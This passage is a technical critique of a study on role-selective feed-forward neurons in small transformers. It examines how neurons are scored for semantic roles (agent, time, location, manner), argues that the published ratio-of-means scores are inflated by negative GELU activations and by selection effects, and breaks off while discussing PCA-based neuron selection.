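# Role-selective feed-forward neurons in small transformers: how they are identified and whether the model uses them

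## Feed-forward neurons, semantic roles and the question of use

A role-selective neuron is a single unit in a language model whose activity varies with the role a phrase plays in the event a sentence describes. For instance, it might be more active on phrases that name the doer of an action than on phrases that name its time or place. Researchers look for such neurons by running a trained model on sentences with known roles and comparing each unit's activity across roles. This comparison shows when a neuron is active, but not whether the model's answers depend on it. Researchers usually test that with ablation, which means removing the neuron's contribution and checking whether the answers change.

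In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers (the kind of network used in current language models) to predict text. They reported neurons selective for agents, times, locations and manners, and then removed those neurons. Small models suit this work because a researcher can train them from scratch at several sizes while keeping the data and vocabulary fixed. Griffiths and Musolesi acknowledge the limitation that these models are very different from commercial systems.

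### Neurons in the feed-forward block

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that vector as a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's starting embedding and everything the earlier layers have added to it. In each layer, an attention block carries information between token positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Both blocks take the stream as input and add their output back to it.

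For a stream vector $x$ of width $d$, which the four models normalise first, the feed-forward block computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{GELU}(x \cdot k_i + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i + c .$$

Here $k_i$ is a vector of input weights, $b_i$ a constant offset, $v_i$ a vector of output weights and $c$ a constant vector. A feed-forward neuron is one of the numbers $a_i$, taken after the nonlinear function GELU. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector, with the number of neurons $m$ typically $4d$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) made the influential conjecture that $k_i$ captures a pattern in the input and $v_i$ represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Ablating a neuron by setting $a_i$ to zero removes only the term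 $a_i v_i$ from that layer's output.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined the nonlinear function $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A large positive input passes through almost unchanged (an input of 3 gives 2.996), and a large negative input gives an output near zero. The older ReLU function outputs exactly zero for every negative input, but *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that GELU's output is below zero for every negative input and returns towards zero as the input becomes very negative. By direct calculation, the lowest value is about −0.17, at an input near −0.75. Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, explains the dip by the function's slope, $\Phi(z) + z\,\phi(z)$,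 where $\phi$ is the normal density. The second term is negative whenever $z$ is, and for $z$ below about −0.75 it outweighs the first, which makes the slope negative.

A neuron with a slightly negative activation still contributes to the stream, in the direction opposite to $v_i$. A neuron's average activation over many sentences can be close to zero or negative, which makes any score that divides by that average unreliable.

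A neuron also does not have to stand for one thing that a person could name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term superposition for cases where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that some features must then overlap, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. One neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated features.

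### Semantic roles, PropBank and QA-SRL

A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in the event a verb describes, such as who acted, what was affected, or when, where or how it happened. A phrase's grammatical position does not determine its role. *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005) gives the examples "John broke the window" and "The window broke". The window is the object in the first sentence and the subject in the second, but it is what breaks in both.

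Palmer and colleagues built the Proposition Bank, or PropBank, to record such roles for every verb in the Penn Treebank, a large corpus of parsed English. They numbered the roles separately for each verb because linguists have not agreed on one list that fits all verbs. For "cut" in the sense of slicing, ARG0 is the cutter, ARG1 the thing cut, ARG2 the medium or source and ARG3 the instrument. ARG0 is generally a typical agent, and ARG1 a typical patient or theme, the thing affected. The higher numbers vary in meaning between verbs. ARG2, for example, is the instrument for "kick" but the person or place something comes from for "accept". Labels beginning with ARGM mark modifiers that can attach to any verb, such as time, location and manner.

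A constructed sentence shows the main labels together: "Yesterday the baker quickly cut the bread in the kitchen."

| Phrase | PropBank label | Role | Question that picks it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| the baker | ARG0 | agent | Who cut something? |
| the bread | ARG1 | theme | What did someone cut? |
| yesterday | ARGM-TMP | time | When did someone cut something? |
| in the kitchen | ARGM-LOC | location | Where did someone cut something? |
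| quickly | ARGM-MNR | manner | How did someone cut something? |

The questions follow the QA-SRL format, which *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer, 2015) proposed as a way for people without training in linguistics to annotate semantic roles. An annotator sees a sentence and one of its verbs, builds questions from a seven-slot template, and answers each with words from the sentence. The annotation guide is 5 pages long, compared with 89 for PropBank's. Ten part-time annotators covered more than 3,000 sentences and nearly 8,000 verbs, roughly half from newswire and half from Wikipedia. FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues later collected over 250,000 question-answer pairs for *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (2018).

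The two schemes agree well on who did what, but less well on the circumstances. When He and colleagues compared their newswire annotations with PropBank, 85.9% of the pairs with a "who" or "what" question matched exactly one PropBank relation, compared with 59.9% for other questions, such as those about time, place and manner. Many of the mismatches are sensible inferences by the annotators. For a sentence in which a musician plays a tune because it is his mother's birthday, one annotator answered a "when" question with the birthday, although no time phrase is attached to "play". Three of the four roles for which Griffiths and Musolesi removed neurons (time, location and manner) belong to this less reliable group.

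### The four models and their task

All four models follow the decoder-only GPT-2 design, so they process each token using only that token and the ones before it. They differ in depth and width. The last column of the table is calculated from the published settings (layers × 4 × width); Griffiths and Musolesi do not report it.

| Model | Layers | Width | Transformer parameters | Parameters including embeddings | Feed-forward neurons |
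|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 128 | 0.4M | 4.4M | 1,024 |
| Small | 4 | 256 | 3.2M | 11.1M | 4,096 |
| Base | 6 | 512 | 18.9M | 34.8M | 12,288 |
| Medium | 8 | 768 | 56.7M | 80.5M | 24,576 |

Griffiths and Musolesi trained each model to predict the next token on WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. This gave the Medium model roughly 1.8 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 or so recommended in a well-known scaling study, and training stopped before the model had converged. Its results therefore come from a network that is undertrained as well as larger.

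They then turned to the 2015 QA-SRL data. The model receives the question, a separator token and the sentence, in that order, and has to mark the answer inside the sentence. Putting the question first lets the model use all of it while processing each word of the sentence. (It also means that activity on those words can reflect the question word itself, and "who" or "when" is already a strong clue to the role.) The part that produces the answer is very simple. If $h_t$ is the model's final vector at token $t$, two learned vectors give each token a score as the start of the answer and a score as its end:

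$$s_t = h_t \cdot w_{\mathrm{start}}, \qquad e_t = h_t \cdot w_{\mathrm{end}} .$$

Griffiths and Musolesi dropped the roughly 9% of examples in which the answer text occurs more than once. They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over tokens. If the right answer is "the baker" and the model marks "the baker quickly", two of the three marked tokens are correct, so precision is 2/3. The model marked both tokens of the right answer, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8.

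QA-SRL supplies questions and answers but not the role labels needed to search for agent neurons. Griffiths and Musolesi got these labels from a BERT-based parser in the AllenNLP toolkit, which scores 86.5 F1 on a standard role-labelling benchmark. The parser marks the PropBank arguments of every verb. If at least 50% of a QA-SRL answer overlaps with one of those arguments, the answer takes that argument's label; otherwise it is labelled "Unknown". Of the validation answers, 55.8% are labelled as themes, 20.8% as agents, 8.2% as times and 5.6% as locations. The remaining 9.6% includes manner.

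The labels are probably noisier than 86.5 F1 suggests, but this is an inference because Griffiths and Musolesi report no accuracy for the finished labels. In "Mary said the dog slept in the park", the answer to "Where did something sleep?" is "in the park", the location of "slept". That answer also lies wholly inside "the dog slept in the park", the ARG1 of "said". Both arguments pass the 50% test, and the published description gives no rule for choosing between them. Random mislabelling of this kind would blur the differences between roles and make neurons look less selective than they are. Mislabelling that depends on sentence structure could be worse, because it could create differences unrelated to the role.

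### Role information in the frozen models

Griffiths and Musolesi tested whether the models had learned anything about roles, since there would otherwise be little point in searching for role neurons. They compared three versions of each model on the question-answering task. In full fine-tuning, they updated every parameter. In the frozen probe, they kept the pretrained transformer layers fixed and trained only the token embeddings and the two scoring vectors. In the random baseline, they trained the same parts but kept the transformer layers fixed at their random initial values, without pre-training. The first three columns of results show F1 in per cent, averaged over five runs, and the last shows results from a stricter test.

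| Model | Random baseline | Frozen probe | Full fine-tuning | Gain from pre-training with embeddings also frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | −0.5 (p = 0.38) |
| Small | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | +0.5 (p = 0.59) |
| Base | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | +2.7 (p = 0.004) |
| Medium | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | +3.6 (p = 0.002) |

The frozen probe beats the random baseline by 12 to 19 points at every size, so the pretrained layers contain information useful for the task. Fine-tuning improves performance further, with the biggest gains in the larger models. The frozen probe accounts for 60% of the total improvement over the baseline in the Tiny model and 47% in the Medium one.

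The token embeddings stayed trainable in this set-up, however, so the model was only partly frozen. In the Tiny model, a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and a width of 128 give the embeddings about 3.8 million parameters, compared with 0.4 million in the frozen transformer layers. Griffiths and Musolesi kept the embeddings trainable because the models had not been trained with the separator token in that function, and with fixed embeddings they might have failed simply because they could not tell the question from the sentence. They also point out that an embedding is the same wherever its word occurs. "The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" contain identical embeddings, so anything that distinguishes the biter from the bitten must come from the transformer layers. This is true, but trained embeddings can still give those layers inputs that suit the task much better than the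 original ones did.

A stricter test therefore allowed only the separator's embedding and the scoring vectors to change. The advantage of pre-training falls from 18.1 points to 2.7 in the Base model and from 18.6 to 3.6 in the Medium one, and the two smaller models show no detectable advantage. Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the smaller models' result to a bottleneck, since one trainable token in a network of two or four layers may be too little to convey what the task requires. On these numbers, it is just as possible that the smaller models hold very little role information for the scoring vectors to pick up.

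Some evidence favours their reading. They also trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of individual layers before the models had seen any QA-SRL data, and these reached 10 to 26% F1. At checkpoints throughout pre-training, probes on the embedding layer scored about 10 points below those on the transformer layers, so even in small models the transformer layers add information beyond the identity of the words. That information may not be about roles, though. A probe that has learned where noun phrases begin and end will mark spans more accurately, and so get a higher token-level F1, even if it cannot tell an agent from a theme. The case for looking inside these models is therefore reasonable, but much weaker than the 12-to-19-point gap suggests.

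### Decodable, selective, used

Role information is decodable if a simple classifier can read it from a model's activations. Scores like those above are evidence about decodability, not about any single neuron. A neuron is role-selective if its activation differs between one role and the others. It is causally used if changing its activation changes the model's behaviour on that role by more than a fair control would. The baker sentence, with some invented numbers, shows why none of these claims implies the next.

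Suppose that 100 neurons in one layer are each slightly more active on agents such as "the baker" than on other phrases, by 0.2 of a standard deviation, and that their noise is independent and normally distributed. With equal numbers of agents and non-agents, a cut-off on one neuron's activation would classify about 54% of phrases correctly, barely above chance. Summing all 100 activations multiplies the difference between agents and other phrases by 100 but the noise by only 10, so the gap grows to 2 standard deviations and a cut-off on the sum would classify about 84% correctly. The agent role can therefore be decoded from the layer, even though each neuron differs so little between roles that a search for agent neurons would find none worth reporting.

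A different neuron in the layer might have an activation of 2.0 on "the baker" and every other agent, and 0.1 on everything else. It would clearly be selective, but whether it affects the answer depends on its output vector $v_i$, which comparing activations does not measure. If $v_i$ is perpendicular to both scoring vectors and no later layer responds to that direction, the term $a_i v_i$ is added to the stream without changing the output. The model would still answer "the baker" to "Who cut something?" if the neuron were deleted.

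Suppose instead that the output vector adds 0.5 to the start score for each unit of activation (ignoring normalisation). The neuron then contributes 1.0 to the score of "the baker" and 0.05 to that of "the bread". If "the baker" was ahead by 0.6, deleting the neuron leaves it 0.35 behind and the model gives the wrong answer, so the neuron has a causal effect. To conclude that the model uses it for the agent role, researchers would still have to show that deleting other, equally active neurons harms answers to agent questions less, because removing almost any active part of a network disturbs its output to some extent.

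Causal importance does not imply selectivity either. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 on every phrase in every sentence could be indispensable to the task, but a search for role-selective neurons would miss it. A selective neuron may also make the model worse at handling the role it responds to. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some feed-forward neurons have output weights nearly opposite to their input weights, which may mean that they remove information from the stream. Deleting an agent-selective neuron of that kind could make a model better at finding agents, and Griffiths and Musolesi measured an improvement on agents in their two larger models.

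## Scoring how selective a single neuron is

To find role-selective neurons, researchers give each neuron a score for each role, which is high when the neuron's activity separates that role from the others. They compute the score from a set of phrases with known roles, using one activation per phrase. Phrases usually cover several tokens, so researchers have to combine the activations or choose one. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) pools a unit's responses over a whole sentence, while *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) takes the value at the last token. In the formulas below, $\mu_r$ is a neuron's mean activation on phrases with role $r$, $\mu_{-r}$ is its mean on all other phrases, and $p_r$ is the share of phrases with role $r$.

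### The ratio of means

Griffiths and Musolesi divide a neuron's mean activation for the target role by its mean across all roles, $\mu$:

$$\text{ratio}_r = \frac{\mu_r}{\mu} .$$

They looked for neurons with a ratio above 10 and published nine from the Small model, whose four layers are numbered from 0.

| Role | Layer | Neuron | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0 | 41 | 40.7 |
| Agent | 1 | 343 | 28.3 |
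| Location | 0 | 180 | 31.5 |
| Location | 1 | 530 | 36.2 |
| Time | 0 | 665 | 22.1 |
| Time | 1 | 817 | 19.8 |
| Time | 1 | 826 | 18.4 |
| Manner | 0 | 412 | 15.2 |
| Manner | 2 | 891 | 14.7 |

Most of these ratios are too high to mean what they seem to mean. Griffiths and Musolesi do not discuss this; it is an inference from their stated definition. Suppose that activations were never negative and that the overall mean counted every phrase once. Then

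$$\mu = p_r\mu_r + (1-p_r)\mu_{-r} \;\ge\; p_r\mu_r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mu_r}{\mu} \le \frac{1}{p_r} .$$

Agents make up 20.8% of the answers, so an agent neuron could score at most 1/0.208, or about 4.8, which it would reach if it were active only on agents. The limit would be 12.2 for time and 17.9 for location, and all seven agent, time and location neurons in the table exceed their limits. The manner neurons might not, because manner is only part of the remaining 9.6% of answers, and a share below 6.6% would allow a ratio of 15.2.

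If the overall mean instead gave each role equal weight, the ratio could not exceed the number of roles. Griffiths and Musolesi use eight role labels in their numerical analyses and about 14 in some of their plots. The ratios for the agent, time and location neurons exceed both numbers.

The likely explanation is that these neurons have negative mean activations on some roles, which GELU allows. The negative values partly cancel the positive ones, which shrinks the denominator. The next table shows the effect for an invented neuron whose mean activation is 0.40 on agents, which make up 20.8% of phrases.

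| Mean on other phrases | Overall mean | Ratio | Gap between agents and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.123 | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.083 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
| −0.05 | 0.044 | 9.2 | 0.45 |
| −0.09 | 0.012 | 34 | 0.49 |
| −0.11 | −0.004 | −102 | 0.51 |

Moving the other phrases' mean from −0.05 to −0.09 widens the gap by 9% but makes the ratio almost four times as large. If that mean falls a little further, the overall mean crosses zero and the ratio becomes a large negative number, even though the neuron now separates agents slightly better. Sampling error alone can also change the ratio a lot. If the activations have a standard deviation of 0.3 and there are 4,000 phrases, an overall mean of 0.012 is uncertain by about ±0.009, so the ratio of 34 could be anything from 19 to 165.

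A neuron can have a high ratio even if it is less active on the role than on other phrases. For example, a neuron with a mean activation of −0.10 on agents and 0.023 on other phrases has a slightly negative overall mean, and dividing the agent mean by the overall mean gives a ratio of about 39.

This all assumes that the denominator is the mean across *all* roles, as the paper defines it. If the calculation used the mean across the *other* roles instead, the ratio would have no upper limit, and 40.7 would be possible without any negative values. Either way, the table doesn't show how well the nine neurons separate their roles, because that also depends on how much the activations vary.

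### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a score from neuroscience to image classifiers. It divides the difference between two means by their sum:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean across all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Unlike the ratio, it has the same maximum for rare and common classes.

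The score stays between 0 and 1 in Morcos and colleagues' networks because they used ReLU, which never outputs negative values. GELU can, so the score can exceed 1, as it does for the neuron with means of 0.40 and −0.05, which scores 1.29. *Feature contamination* (2024) applies a variant to GELU layers that compares the highest class mean with the mean over all classes, and uses absolute values and a tiny constant in the denominator. This keeps the score from going above 1, but any neuron with a positive highest mean and a negative overall mean scores almost exactly 1, whether the gap between them is large or small.

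Both versions also ignore the spread of activations within a class. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found a unit in AlexNet, an image classifier, with an index of 0.9 for monarch butterflies, although only 8% of the monarch images activated it more strongly than every non-monarch image did. In the same layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed had an index above 0.9. The choice of score can also affect later results. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), neurons with a high selectivity index mattered no more than random ones, while neurons chosen by a different score mattered more.

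### Scores that take account of spread

The score known as d-prime, from signal-detection theory, measures the gap between two means in units of their typical standard deviation:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_r - \mu_{-r}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{-r}^2)/2}} .$$

If both standard deviations are 0.3, the invented neurons with ratios of 9.2 and 34 have d-primes of 1.50 and 1.63, which reflects how similar the two neurons are. Adding a constant to every activation leaves d-prime unchanged, so a mean near zero causes no problem. A negative value means that the neuron is less active on the role. However, d-prime reduces each group to a mean and a standard deviation, which describe a neuron poorly if its activation is near zero on most phrases and very high on a few.

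The F-statistic from analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares all $R$ roles at once. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) includes it among several scores for ranking neurons in language models. With $n_r$ phrases in role $r$, $N$ phrases in total and $a_{ri}$ the activation on phrase $i$ of role $r$,

$$F = \frac{\sum_r n_r(\mu_r-\mu)^2/(R-1)}{\sum_r\sum_i (a_{ri}-\mu_r)^2/(N-R)} .$$

The top line measures how far the role means lie from the overall mean, and the bottom line how much activations vary within a role. A large F shows that at least one role differs from the rest, but not which one. F also grows with the amount of data. With 10,000 phrases, 2,080 of them agents, a d-prime of only 0.1 between agents and the rest gives an F of about 16 and a p-value of about 0.00005. Such a neuron would still be almost useless for telling agents from other phrases. (Griffiths and Musolesi apply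 an F-test to combinations of neurons found by principal component analysis, not to single neurons.)

### Scores based on ranking

Researchers can also treat a neuron as a classifier. They rank all phrases from the highest activation to the lowest and check whether phrases with the target role come near the top. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen target phrase has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other phrase, with ties counting as half:

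$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(a_r > a_{-r}) + \tfrac12 P(a_r = a_{-r}) .$$

A value of 0.5 means no separation, and a value below 0.5 means that the neuron is less active on the role. Average precision, which *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* and *Psychological Concept Neurons* both use, depends more on the top of the ranking:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})P_k .$$

$P_k$ is the share of the top $k$ phrases that have the role, and $R_k$ is the share of all phrases with the role that appear in the top $k$.

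Suppose a list of ten phrases contains two agents, ranked first and fourth. The first agent outranks all eight non-agents and the second outranks six of them, so AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Precision is 1 at the first agent and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. If every non-agent now appears ten times, AUC stays at 0.875, but the second agent drops to rank 22 and average precision falls to 0.55. Average precision is therefore more sensitive than AUC to false alarms when a role is rare. But its chance level is roughly the role's share of phrases, about 0.21 for agents and 0.06 for locations, so its values are hard to compare across roles. It also misses neurons that mark a role by being unusually inactive when phrases are ranked from high to low activation.

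Both scores depend only on the order of the activations, not their size. GELU can change that order, so the scores can differ depending on whether researchers use the values before or after it. For example, GELU turns −1 into −0.159 and −3 into −0.004, which reverses their order. *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses the values before the nonlinear function.

### Mutual information and overlap

Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the role. If $f_r$ is the distribution of activations on role $r$ and $f$ the distribution on all phrases,

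$$I = \sum_r p_r \int f_r(a)\,\log_2\frac{f_r(a)}{f(a)}\,da .$$

Morcos and colleagues used mutual information as a check on their index because a unit with a little information about every class has a low index. Mutual information detects such units, and it also detects distributions that differ in shape but have the same mean. It does not show which role a neuron distinguishes, and it gives higher scores to neurons that detect common roles. With the role shares in the QA-SRL data, a perfect on-off detector of agents carries 0.74 bits, compared with 0.31 for a perfect detector of locations. Mutual information also has to be estimated, because the distributions are unknown. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* estimates it from the distances between neighbouring data points.

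These scores use negative activations, and there is evidence that this matters. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons specific to one human language. Earlier methods counted how often a neuron's activation was positive in each language, which misses a neuron whose activations on English text form a separate group below zero. The paper measures the overlap between two distributions, $\int \min(f_r, f_s)\,da$, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are completely separate. It used this measure to find English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and altering them made the model worse at predicting English text. Altering the English neurons found by the earlier methods had no measurable effect. Llama's nonlinear function, SiLU, also gives small negative outputs.

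### Choosing the best of thousands

Testing each of the Small model's 4,096 feed-forward neurons against eight roles takes 32,768 tests, so about three would pass a threshold of p = 0.0001 even if no neuron were related to any role. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000015.

A stricter threshold limits false discoveries, but the scores of the neurons that pass it are still too high. Suppose 4,096 neurons have no connection with location and are scored on 1,000 phrases, 56 of which are locations. Each neuron's d-prime varies around zero with a standard error of about 0.14, so the highest will typically be about 3.6 standard errors above zero, a d-prime of 0.5. On new sentences, that neuron's expected d-prime is zero. The scores of top-ranked selective neurons are also inflated, though less, because a neuron is more likely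 to top the list if chance has raised its score.

The remedy is to choose neurons on one set of sentences and score them on another. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes using the same data for both as circular analysis, or "double dipping". *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gives an example from the language model Qwen 3.5 27B. For each of two measures of task difficulty, an early analysis chose the 50 neurons in one layer that best matched the measure. These neurons appeared to predict the measures better than all 5,120 neurons in the layer, with mean squared errors of 0.79 against 1.98 for one measure and 2.53 against 3.65 for the other. The analysis had corrected for multiple tests, but there was no record that it had chosen the neurons anew within each training portion of the data. When a later analysis did so, the full layer predicted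 both measures better than the chosen neurons.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) had a similar problem with 1,089 candidate locations inside a model and used several protections against it. One was to shuffle the labels, score every location and keep only the highest score, repeating this many times. The best score on the real labels then had to beat the best scores from the shuffled data, which had just as many opportunities to produce a high score by chance. Another was to choose locations on half of the data and score them on the other half, over 200 random splits.

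*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) splits the data in half, ranks each effect by the smaller of its two sizes, and checks that it has the same direction in both halves. It also warns that tests can overstate the evidence when examples share a topic, template or source. QA-SRL has several questions about each sentence, so splitting by question would put parts of the same sentence in both halves. Splitting by sentence, or better by article, avoids this.

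Griffiths and Musolesi selected neurons using all of their validation examples and reported no scores from a second set, so selection, as well as small denominators, probably inflates their published ratios. The two problems compound each other because picking the highest ratios favours neurons whose overall mean happened to be close to zero in that sample.

A neuron can show a real, repeatable difference on held-out data even if the difference is small and training did not produce it. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated randomly connected networks of neurons and compared each cell's AUC with the values from shuffled labels. Depending on the network, between 14% and 82% of cells were significantly selective, although the average AUC was only 0.04 away from 0.5.

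### A better score

The best score for ranking role-selective neurons is probably the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation and a label that is 1 for the target role and 0 otherwise. It accounts for the spread of activations, its sign shows whether the neuron is more or less active for the role, and it does not change if a constant is added to every activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared it with 17 other measures of how well a concept matches a neuron. One test removed half of the correct labels at random, and another added enough random labels to double the number. A good score should fall in both cases, and correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons in each. When labels were missing, the AUC of the neuron as a classifier fell for only 53% of neurons and the difference between means for 60%. The equivalent of average precision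 gave borderline results. Correlation was also the best at picking out the correct concept for neurons whose function was already known.

A neuron can have a high AUC for one role even if it responds equally to another. If a neuron were equally active on times and places and inactive on everything else, its AUC for location would be 0.96, because times are only a small share of the phrases that are not locations. Its correlation with location would be 0.61, compared with 1.0 for "time or place".

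Correlation can also be distorted by a few extreme activations, and for the same d-prime it is lower for rarer roles. A d-prime of 1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 for agents but 0.22 for locations. Correlation therefore works best alongside separate AUCs for the target role against each other role. For the time-and-place neuron, the AUC for location against time is 0.5, which is chance level, so the neuron does not distinguish between the two roles.

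Neuron 41 in layer 0 is the top agent neuron in the published table, with a ratio of 40.7. The ratio could be high because the neuron responds clearly to agents, or mostly because its overall mean is near zero. Its mean and standard deviation for each role, and its correlation and lowest pairwise AUC on new sentences, would show which.

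## Grouping neurons with principal component analysis

Griffiths and Musolesi used a different method, principal component analysis (PCA), to choose which neurons to remove from their models. PCA finds patterns in which many neurons vary together, and they removed the neurons that contributed most to the patterns related to roles. They do not explain how these neurons relate to the nine in their table of ratios.

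### The selection procedure

The procedure starts with one vector of activations $a_k$ per layer for each validation example $k$. A layer of the Small model has 1,024 feed-forward neurons, so each vector has 1,024 entries. If $\bar a$ is the average vector over all $N$ examples, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(a_k-\bar a)(a_k-\bar a)^{\top}.$$

Its diagonal entries are the variances of single neurons, and the other entries show how pairs of neurons vary together. The first principal component is the unit-length vector $u_1$ along which the activations vary most. Each later component does the same among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. Every component satisfies

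$$C u_j = \lambda_j u_j ,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$. The $i$-th entry of $u_j$ is the loading of neuron $i$, which is its weight in that component.

Each example then gets a score on each component, $z_{jk} = u_j \cdot (a_k - \bar a)$. Griffiths and Musolesi applied the ANOVA F-test to these scores and kept the components whose average score differed between roles with p < 0.0001. They took the five neurons with the largest absolute loadings from each of these components, up to 20 neurons per layer.

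The threshold lets few components pass by chance. If none of a layer's 1,024 components were related to roles, only about 0.1 would pass on average. But components that differ only trivially between roles can pass, as single neurons can. By calculation, with eight roles and 10,000 examples, a component can pass when roles account for only 0.3% of the variance in its scores.

The cap of 20 is also the same for every model, so the procedure selects at most 3.9% of the feed-forward neurons in the Tiny model but at most 0.65% in the Medium one, a difference that Griffiths and Musolesi do not discuss. If removing the selected neurons does less harm in a larger model, one possible reason is that they are a much smaller share of its feed-forward neurons.

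### Choices the paper leaves unstated

The published description omits several choices that could change which neurons the procedure selects, including how to get a single vector from an example with many tokens. Griffiths and Musolesi give a rule only for a separate comparison of layers before and after fine-tuning, where they averaged over all tokens. If they did the same here and included the question, a component could simply separate "who" questions from "when" questions. If they averaged over the sentence alone, without showing the model the question, "Who cut something?" and "When did someone cut something?" would have identical vectors for the baker sentence but different role labels. Averaging over the answer's tokens would suit the purpose best.

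They also do not mention whether they standardised the activations by dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation. Without this step, neurons with large variances tend to dominate the first components. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses PCA only for plots and states that the activations are centred but not standardised. It also checks whether the first component mainly tracks the length of the activation vectors, and repeats the analysis after scaling every vector to the same length.

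The description also gives no rule for assigning a role to each neuron. The F-test does not provide one, and a component can separate several roles at once. Suppose that agents have an average score of +1 on a component, locations −1 and all other roles 0. A neuron with a loading of 0.4 tends to be more active on agents, and one with a loading of −0.4 tends to be more active on locations. The procedure selects both because it ignores the sign, so another rule is needed to identify the agent neuron. The ratio of means could have been used for this, but small denominators would have caused problems.

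These choices matter in the Small model, where quantity neurons take up most of the 20 places throughout the network. Time neurons appear in all four layers, while agent, location and manner neurons are mostly in the first two. Quantity is one of the parser's finer labels and is rare among the answers. In their numerical analyses, Griffiths and Musolesi merge such labels into the ARG2 category or treat them as noise.

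They do not explain why quantity is so prominent. Numerals may produce unusually large activations in some neurons, which would give those neurons high variances and therefore high loadings. Whatever the reason, quantity neurons leave fewer places on the list for the four roles that the ablations tested, so a neuron that responds to agents could be left out.

### A worked example with two neurons

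A high loading shows that a neuron contributes a lot to a component, but not that it separates roles well. For example, a clear neuron and a noisy neuron might both be measured on 1,000 phrases, half of which are agents. After PCA subtracts each neuron's overall mean, both neurons average 0.5 on agents and −0.5 on other phrases. The standard deviation within each group is 0.5 for the clear neuron and 3 for the noisy one, so their d-primes are 2 and 0.33, respectively.

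If the noise in the two neurons is independent, the difference between the groups adds 0.25 to each variance and accounts for all of the covariance:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5^2 + 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 3^2 + 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 9.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component has loadings of about 0.03 on the clear neuron and 1.00 on the noisy one, so it is almost wholly the noisy neuron. Its average score is 0.514 on agents and −0.514 on other phrases, with a variance of 8.99 within each group. This gives

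$$F \approx \frac{1000 \times 0.514^2}{8.99} \approx 29 ,$$

and a p-value below 0.0000001. The component passes the test easily, and its largest loading belongs to the noisy neuron. The second component is almost wholly the clear neuron and passes with an F of about 917. Taking the top neuron from each component would therefore put both on the list, even though one separates the groups six times as well as the other.

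Standardising the activations removes the bias towards neurons with high variance but does not identify the better neuron. Both variances become 1 and the covariance becomes 0.12, so the two neurons have equal loadings of 0.71 on the first component. Two correlated, standardised neurons always have loadings of equal size, however well each neuron separates the roles.

PCA is more useful when a role is weakly encoded across many neurons. In the earlier example, 100 neurons each differ between agents and other phrases by 0.2 of a standard deviation. With equal numbers of agents and non-agents, the variance of the activations along the direction that weights all 100 neurons equally is twice the variance along any perpendicular direction. Given enough phrases, PCA would find that direction without role labels, and the scores would separate agents with a d-prime of 2. Keeping only the top five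 neurons would lose most of that separation. All 100 have the same true loading, so the top five would be a random selection, with a combined d-prime of only 0.45.

### Variance explained and the plots of roles

The share of variance explained by a component is its variance $\lambda_j$ divided by the sum of the variances of all components. Griffiths and Musolesi report the share explained by the first two components of each model's final feed-forward layer. The last two columns compare this with the share two components would explain if all components had equal variance, calculated from the layer's width.

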